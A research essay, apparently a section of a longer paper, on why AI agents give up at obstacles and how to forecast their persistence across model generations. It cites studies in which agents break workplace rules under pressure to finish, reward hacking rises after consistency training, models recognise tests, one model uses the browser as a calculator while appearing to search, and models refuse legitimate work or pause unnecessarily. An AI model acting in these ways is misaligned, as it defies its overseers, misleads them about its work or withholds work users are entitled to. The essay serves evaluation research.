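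There is better evidence that models use their estimates of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models could accept or decline a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Every model was overconfident, but chose roughly rationally given the chances it reported. Some were averse to risk. Failures led Claude Sonnet 3.5 to accept far fewer contracts, although the success rate it predicted fell only a little. A risk-averse agent may stop even when V is somewhat above c/p, so the ceiling is exact only for a risk-neutral agent.

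Training can make an agent more pessimistic without making it less able. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believed they were incapable. Compared with models trained on the opposite belief, these models were three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly. The study tested short answers, not long tasks, but an agent with similar pessimism might abandon a detour that it could easily complete.

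### Three explanations for one stop

An agent may stop at a hard obstacle because getting around it would take too much effort, because its objective is so weak that hardly any detour is worthwhile, or because training taught it to stop there. The agent would stop in all three cases, so seeing it stop does little to show which explanation is right.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little. Leave out training for now, and start with even odds between a costly detour and a weak objective. If the detour is costly, the agent stops with probability 0.95. If the objective is weak, it stops with probability 0.98. After one stop, the probability that the objective is weak is

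0.98 / (0.95 + 0.98) ≈ 0.51.

One stop has moved our belief from 50% to about 51%. Now give the agent the tool it was missing, which makes the detour cheap. An agent that had stopped because of the cost should now stop with probability 0.2, and one with a weak objective with probability 0.9. If it stops again, the probability of a weak objective becomes

(0.98 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

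If the agent continues, the probability falls to about 11%. It would take about 48 more stops without the tool to move our belief as far as the one stop with it, even if each counted as independent evidence. Repeating the test without the tool, where every explanation predicts the same result, is therefore a poor use of runs.

The 82% figure holds only if we ignore the possibility that the agent was trained to halt. Suppose we include that possibility and treat all three explanations as equally likely at the start. Suppose an agent trained to halt stops with probability 0.97 without the tool and 0.9 with it. Suppose also that it was trained to follow a rule against the detour, and that once someone lifts the rule, it stops with probability 0.2, while the other two kinds of agent stop as often as they did with the tool.

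| Evidence so far | Costly detour | Weak objective | Trained readiness to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Stopped without the tool | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Stopped again with the tool | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Stopped again with the rule lifted | 4% | 79% | 17% |

The tool makes a burdensome detour an unlikely explanation for giving up, but only lifting the rule can distinguish a weak objective from the effect of training. The table also leaves out cases where an agent has several of these reasons at once.

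### What to change, and what to expect

Researchers can make five kinds of change to the situation in which an agent stopped. The cost model and the idea of a trained stop predict the following:

| Change | Costly detour | Weak objective | Trained readiness to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the detour cheaper | Continues once the cost is below V | Stops unless the detour is almost free | Stops |
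| Reveal a working route | Continues if it can carry the route out cheaply | Stops | Stops if the route breaks the rule |
| Raise the stakes | Continues once V is above the cost | Continues only if the new stakes matter to it | Stops if the rule is strict, may continue if it is a preference |
| State that the task is solvable | Continues if doubt was holding it back | Stops | Stops |
| Lift the rule | Stops | Stops | Continues |

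Any of these changes could give misleading results if the agent recognises that it is being tested. It might continue because it expects a grader to reward finishing, or stop because it suspects a test of restraint. If a note describing a perfect workaround turned up just after a failure, many people would be suspicious too. The changes should therefore resemble ordinary events at work, such as a colleague restoring a tool.

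### Cheaper detours

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, varied how much a model lost by looking further before answering. In their simplest task, one of three boxes held a prize. The model could check a box, which reduced the value of the prize, or commit to a guess. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when it was. The best strategy depends on those odds, so the low figure doesn't show that the model was unable to weigh the benefit of checking against the loss in value. With its reasoning switched off, the model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games, even when it was given the odds.

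When it answered questions, the same model adapted only weakly to the penalty for looking up facts. In a task that involved data files, a copy trained to earn the highest reward always tested a file's format before running its code, whether the penalty for testing was relatively small or large. An agent that ignores a lower penalty may therefore be following a habit or may not know its odds. Researchers should tell the agent the odds as well as lower the penalty before they conclude that its objective is weak.

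### Revealed routes

Showing an agent a route to its goal can greatly increase what it achieves. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated project to get lamps made, a model called Sol produced an average of 1.0 lamps per trial. With a hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well, it averaged 9.2. Without the hint, Sol turned down useful folding stands because it judged their price against the price of an electrical part instead of against its budget. To an observer, this could have looked like a lack of interest in making lamps.

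Vague hints help much less. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) gave six models household tasks in which the order of steps mattered. A reminder to consider how the requirements depended on one another changed success rates by −2.8% to +5.2%. Adding an example, about a mug that must be heated before it goes on the table, raised one model from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered another from 89.7% to 85.3%. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), agents did better on exploratory AI research tasks when they had the reference solution, but weak coding still limited them. So a model that stops after a hint may still find the detour too hard.

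It is also unclear why a model continues after a hint, because it may take the hint as an instruction or as permission. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, Wang (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to settle a question, open since 2012, about a machine-learning algorithm. The models often refused to work on the problem because they recognised it as open, and urging them to continue led to no real progress. The breakthrough came when Claude outlined a specific way to build a counterexample and Wang explicitly told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue it.

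The refusals fit well with the explanation that an attempt would take too much effort for its chance of success, since a famous open problem seems unlikely to be solved. But the successful prompt contained both an approach and an instruction to follow it, and it came after many other exchanges, so the case can't show which of these led to the success. A controlled test would need one group of runs with only the approach, one with only the instruction, and one with both.

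### Higher stakes

Promising a model money is the easiest way to try to raise the stakes, but it may not raise them. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight short tasks, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it ruled out payment, a difference chance could easily explain.

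Other experiments have changed models' effort with prompts and settings, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models they tested always make the greatest effort their design allows. Their tasks also left little room for persistence, because the models had to reason and answer within 2,048 tokens and already averaged at least 90% on four of the eight tasks.

The models also had no way to receive or spend the money. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive that exists only as text isn't guaranteed to have an effect, because that depends on how the model reacts to the words. Barkan and colleagues also offered contracts that paid imaginary money, yet the models' decisions made sense in terms of the payoffs. Perhaps models use stated payoffs to choose between options but don't work harder for them. But Barkan and colleagues never varied the payoffs,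 so their experiment can't show how models respond to higher stakes.

Researchers would do better to raise the stakes through the task itself. If the user needed the missing sales summary for a decision that afternoon, finishing it would matter more for the user's purpose, and the agent wouldn't have to want anything for itself. Researchers would also have to check what the agent did with any extra time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra paused deliberately after it appeared to have finished in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify. If they had measured only elapsed time, the pauses would have looked like persistence.

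### Saying that the task is solvable

If an agent stopped because it doubted that a solution existed, telling it that one exists should help it continue. Everitt and colleagues could test this with their falling tower by telling the agent that the wind has dropped and the next tower will stand. An agent that had expected another collapse should then rebuild.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers weaker evidence. It compared two ways of having models solve the same puzzles. When a model worked through a puzzle in stages, it wrote much less on the harder versions. When agents worked through it in dialogue, they failed but kept writing at length, often moving back and forth. The paper suggests that the agents recognised the puzzle as solvable, but that is a guess about their beliefs, and they may have been stuck in a loop.

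Statements about solvability can also change what a model reports without changing how hard it tries. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested a warning, rather than a promise that a solution exists, on engineering problems, some of which were flawed. The warning raised the number of flawed problems that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected from one to all nine, but five models also began to reject sound problems. Results also varied between runs, with Claude Opus 5 rejecting 3, 6 and 9 of the same nine problems in three runs without any warning. A promise that a solution exists might have the reverse effect and lead a model to present a wrong answer as a success, so researchers should check the result as well as whether the agent continued.

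### Lifting the rule

The clearest results come from testing agents with and without a rule that keeps them from fully reaching their goal. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 simulated workplace scenarios. The rule required the agent to leave something alone, such as a payment that still needed a signature. In one version the user stated the rule, in another it appeared only in an internal document, and in a third there was no rule.

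Without added pressure to persist, the models took the action in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated the rule, 32.2% when the rule was in a document, and 88% when there was no rule. For GLM 5.3, the rates in the same three conditions were 0%, 0.5% and 94.3%. Most of these models were evidently able and inclined to take the action, so most of the stops were due to the rule rather than to inability or indifference.

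The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the version without a rule also included a circumstance that permitted the action, so Lee and colleagues both removed a ban and added permission. Second, in some runs the model appeared to obey the rule but had failed to do the work. Without a rule, the smallest gpt-oss model took the action in only 63.9% of runs, and in 24.2% of runs it never used any of the office tools.

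The reasons agents gave for stopping were less reliable than the comparison between versions. One sample covered stops on tasks where the same model broke the rule when the harness pressed it to finish. In 88% of these stops, the model cited the rule or a missing approval, which was the right reason but wasn't enough to stop it under pressure.

### What giving up does establish

Giving up is direct evidence of how an agent behaves in its present harness, given the resources it now needs to continue. If an agent stops at the same obstacle in all 50 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its chance of continuing under those conditions is below about 6%. A company that wants the agent to stop there can rely on this result, within that margin, without knowing why the agent stops.

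The estimate no longer holds once the conditions change, which can happen without a new model. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, instructions and reminders to finish raised the share of runs that broke a documented rule from 32.2% to 43.6%, and raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41 across the tasks with rules. A new tool, a larger budget or a colleague's note about a backup file could have a similar effect on an agent that had stopped because continuing took too much effort. Fifty stops would have been strong evidence of what the agent would do without the backup, but almost no evidence of how much it valued the summary.

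## How should persistence scores be extrapolated across model generations?

The 20-step detour was an example of how steadily improving models can keep giving up at an obstacle until one of them gets past it. Suppose V stays at 100 while the expected cost of success at some obstacle halves with each generation, from 1,600 to 25. If agents followed the cost model exactly, they would all stop until the cost fell below 100 and all continue after that. Real agents are less uniform, since they notice different routes from one run to the next and misjudge their chances by different amounts. So let the chance of continuing be

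1 / (1 + (cost/V)²),

which is 50% when the cost equals V. METR's curve for success rates has the same shape. The square is an arbitrary choice that sets how abruptly behaviour changes as the cost falls past V.

| Generation | Expected cost of success | Chance of continuing | Odds of continuing | Chance that 100 runs show no persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.4% | 1 to 256 | 68% |
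| 2 | 800 | 1.5% | 1 to 64 | 21% |
| 3 | 400 | 5.9% | 1 to 16 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 200 | 20% | 1 to 4 | about 0% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 1 to 1 | about 0% |
| 6 | 50 | 80% | 4 to 1 | about 0% |
| 7 | 25 | 94% | 16 to 1 | about 0% |

Anyone who tested only the first three models would probably conclude that persistence was low and growing slowly. A straight line through their percentages predicts 8% for the fourth model and 16% for the seventh, compared with 20% and 94% in the table.

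The odds (the chance of continuing divided by the chance of stopping) are easier to extrapolate. They equal (V/cost)², so they quadruple whenever the cost halves, and their logarithm rises in a straight line from one generation to the next. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recommends odds for comparing rates of behaviour for much the same reason. On its scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

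The choice of scale can change which effect looks bigger. When Lee and colleagues pressed agents to finish their work, gpt-oss-120b's rate of breaking documented rules rose from 64.9% to 89.7%, and Gemma 4 31B's rate of breaking user-stated rules rose from 1.5% to 12.4%. The rise for gpt-oss-120b is more than twice as large in percentage points, but its odds of breaking the rules rose about fivefold, while Gemma's rose about ninefold.

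### Too few runs, too few obstacles

Plotting log-odds doesn't help if the agent never persisted in the test, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. In the example, 100 runs of the first model have about a 68% chance of showing no persistence. That result would only rule out rates above about 3%, and a model with a 3% rate would be one and a half generations ahead of the first model. It would take about 770 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the first model persist at least once.

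Those runs should also cover many different obstacles. A METR researcher estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A test for persistence that occurs 1% of the time has much the same problem, because a few similar obstacles could easily leave out the kind the agent gets past.

An average rate also doesn't show how persistence varies between obstacles. Suppose an agent persists in 1% of its runs, with 100 runs at each obstacle. If it is equally persistent at every obstacle, it will persist at least once at about 63% of them. If all of its persistence comes from a tenth of the obstacles, that figure is only about 10%.

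Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of problem for task success. They used a small number of attempts to predict how many tasks a model would solve at least once in a much larger number. Straight lines fitted on logarithmic scales often gave poor predictions. Estimating how success rates vary between tasks worked better, and in simulations, giving the hardest tasks more of the attempts also helped.

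### What can break the trend

The log-odds stay on a straight line only if V, the training and the harness stay the same. If the fifth model valued the result at 25 instead of 100, it would continue in 5.9% of runs instead of 50%, and we might mistake it for the third model. A new harness that lacks a useful tool could have the same effect if the detour then took four times as much effort.

Training could also cap the rates. If it made every model stop and report in 90% of cases, however much effort the detour took, the seven rates would rise from 0.04% to 9.4% and level off. The rate might then jump from 9% to 94% in a later model without that training, with no gain in capability.

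The scores alone can't show whether costs are falling or V is rising, because the formula depends only on their ratio. If the cost stayed at 1,600 and V doubled with each generation, the seven rates would be the same. Someone who attributed those rates to growing capability would predict well until the developer changed what training rewards.

### What else differs between generations

New models usually differ from their predecessors in more than capability. Developers also change the later training that shapes a model's behavior, its default effort setting, the length of text it can handle, its standing instructions and its tools. Users then give it different work.

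Differences in training may explain some of the wide variation in how models stop. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can write a whole software project from a description. It reports that GPT-5 left 84.5% of tasks unfinished, often because it paused to ask whether to proceed, while Claude Sonnet 4 left only 1.9% unfinished. GPT-5 did much better than Sonnet 4 in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, so a lack of capability probably doesn't explain its pauses.

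The harness can make as much difference. In Chen and colleagues' tests of blocked coding tasks, adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that used the whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. If a developer introduced such a tool along with a new model, the model would look much less persistent than its predecessor. The size of the change would also depend on the model. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so its behaviour hardly changed.

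Even on the same test, scores don't consistently rise or fall from one model generation to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points between two Grok models.

The effect of size can also reverse between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, but in generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash.

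Other tendencies have stayed stable for years. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals varied less within model families than between them, even over several generations. Unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this stability mainly to the later training, and cautions that it may not last if developers change what they train for. A flat trend in persistence could have the same explanation. If so, a new training recipe might end the trend, but falling costs would not.

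### Comparing sizes within one family

A fairer comparison would use models of several sizes from one family, with the same later training, tools, instructions and budget. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for tendencies other than persistence, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Before any corrective training, agreement with a user's stated view rose with model size from 61% to 96%, while false answers fell from 53% to 12%. Risky answers to questions about power, survival and similar topics stayed between 37% and 48%. So even within one model family, how one tendency changes with size is a poor guide to how another does. The models also differ in internal design and early training, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size.

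The same training can affect models of different sizes differently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to answer more consistently. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, these methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in none of the ten runs, and on average reward hacking increased. Researchers who train models to stop readily would therefore have to check the effect at each size.

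The step budget has to be large enough to show whether an agent stopped or just ran out of steps. Chen and colleagues' budget of 80 steps was enough for 98.5% of runs without a lasting obstacle. After 7 or 8 steps, agents facing a lasting obstacle had typically seen enough to know that they needed help. That left about 70 steps in which they could stop or carry on, and the researchers recorded the share of those steps that each agent used.

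### Plotting persistence against cost

Researchers could then plot persistence against the cost of the obstacle instead of the model's release date. They would need to measure that cost separately for each model, for example by telling it to take the detour and recording how many steps it used and how often it succeeded. If the models differ only in capability, their curves should match. In the example, a model of any generation facing a cost of 400 would continue in 5.9% of runs. If a newer model were more persistent at the same cost, something other than capability would have to explain the difference, such as a higher V or different training.

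There is some evidence that conformity works this way. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often twelve models gave in to a unanimous but wrong majority. Size strongly predicted how many problems a model could solve alone, but did not significantly predict how often it conformed. The paper concludes that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the problems. It also cites a study of models that process both images and text, in which larger models resisted better on simple tasks but were as easily swayed as small ones at the limit of their ability. Large models might likewise persist at obstacles that are easy for them but give up as readily as small models at obstacles they find hard.

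Scoring ability and inclination separately would also help. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) did this for robot plans. It compared the rate of safe plans with the product of two scores, one for making workable plans and one for intending to make them safe. Across 18 open models, planning improved with model size, but the intention score stayed between 38% and 57%. For persistence, the two scores would be how often an agent can complete the detour when told to and how often it chooses to try.

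The plot should show both whether the agent continued and whether it succeeded, because too much persistence can lower success. Averages over all obstacles can also mislead, since model size may affect persistence differently at easy and hard obstacles. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, model size affected the consistency of errors differently on easy and hard tasks.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 questions that could each be answered by at least two routes, using different functions, and disabled the first function they tried. Larger models answered more questions, but every model did worse when the function failed, and being larger seemed to help only a little with finding another route. This is some evidence against persistence rising smoothly with capability. But the models tested are well behind current ones, and finding the other route among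 more than 4,000 functions may have taken too much effort for all of them. Their accuracy also doesn't show whether they gave up or kept trying and failed.

### Predicting a model held back from the fit

A good fit to past models is weak evidence that a forecast will work. A better check is to fit the trend without the largest model, predict that model's score, and compare the prediction with the measured result. Canale did this for the number of training examples needed to correct a tendency. For sycophancy, the one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed many more examples than predicted from the smaller models, so the trend appeared to have broken. Two further runs with different random starting points fell within the predicted range. A persistence test that trains only one copy of its largest model could produce the same false alarm, or miss a real change.

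Canale also found that for false answers and risky answers, the computing power needed for correction grew faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones. A single line fitted to all sizes therefore underestimated the computing power needed for the largest models. Extrapolations of persistence scores could be wrong in a similar way if most of the tested models are small.

### How accurate have forecasts of behaviour been?

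Forecasts have worked fairly well when they extend from a few runs to many runs of the same model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts was to produce a behaviour, such as revealing how to make a dangerous chemical. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts.

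Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. That is impressive for such rare behaviour, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. In the seven-generation example, a tenfold error in the odds corresponds to more than one and a half generations of change.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Methods like these could measure low persistence in a current model more precisely, but they don't predict its successor's persistence.

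Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, come closer to forecasting across generations. At OpenAI, they took past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For three releases in the GPT-5 series, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could predict, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

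However, the method was no more accurate on average than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, though it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which is one more reason to keep the harness fixed.

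The method also needs access to the new model, so it is more like an early test than a forecast from weaker models. The ChatGPT forecasts covered only the next reply, whereas an agent may persist over hundreds of steps. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, which is when a detour might first become practical.

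Järviniemi and colleagues tested what makes models act in ways people haven't approved, using more than 600,000 runs to look for trends across 23 models of different capability. The most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more strongly to a conflict between their goals and those of the people around them, but this varied a lot between models. The effect of irrelevant text depended more on the developer than on capability. The researchers don't regard their comparisons between models as conclusive, because the models also differed in training and in how aware they were of their situation.

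Capability forecasts could supply the cost half of the calculation. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) checked their methods against past results for 38 models. They then forecast that, at the beginning of 2026, agents built with little effort to draw out their abilities would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. Even a perfect capability forecast would therefore have to specify the harness, and it would still leave V unknown.

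### Testing each new generation

Evaluators who are unsure of a trend can test it by making the detour easier for the current model instead of waiting for a stronger one. In the example, the first model continues in 0.4% of runs when the detour costs 1,600. If a tool cut that cost to 100, the model should continue in half of its runs, as the fifth model would without help. If it still stopped nearly every time, a forecast based on falling costs would look much less plausible. The test is less reliable if the tool is a poor substitute for the skills a later model will gain.

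Longer runs are also worth trying, mostly for agents that ran out of steps. *BABA-Bench* suggests that a larger step budget could help them but is unlikely to help agents that stop early. An easier detour is the better test for those agents.

Evaluators should repeat both tests for each generation and after any major change to the training or harness. They should choose the obstacles before they see how the new model behaves. If they adjust an obstacle until one model persists, they may have selected a lucky result, and the next model will probably look less persistent. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying changes to their tests on randomly chosen models and situations.

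Obstacles taken from real work would help as well, since models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from transcripts, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of conventional test and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

Whatever the trend, earlier agents' tendency to give up shouldn't count as a lasting safeguard. A company that relies on agents to turn back from a database they aren't allowed to open should also have access controls that would stop an agent that kept trying.

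### What would count against rising persistence?

Too much suspicion would make the strong claim unfalsifiable. If we treated every mild agent as a relentless one that hasn't yet found an easy enough detour, then whenever a new model gave up, someone could say that the detours still took too much effort. Developers would get no credit for training agents to stop, and evaluators could spend a lot of time looking for persistence that isn't there.

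To avoid this, researchers have to state in advance the cost at which they expect persistence to appear and how they will measure it. Suppose they predicted the rates in the table, and the third model then showed no persistence in 100 runs. That result would have a 0.2% chance if their prediction were right and a 68% chance if the rate had stayed at the first model's 0.4%, so it would favour a flat trend by about 290 to 1. They could reply that V must have fallen, but the forecast assumed a constant V, so it would still have failed.

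The strong claim would be seriously weakened if larger and smaller models with the same training persisted equally often at a detour that took little effort for the larger models and a lot for the smaller ones. For this test, the detour would have to be allowed by the rules and take the smaller models enough effort to matter. It would also count against the claim if individual models stopped just as often when the required effort was 25 as when it was 1,600, since that would suggest that effort has little to do with whether they stop.

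A forecast of no change is a serious alternative to one based on falling costs, because it predicted GPT-5.4's persistence well. Evaluators should prefer it if it keeps making better predictions over several generations with large gains in capability.
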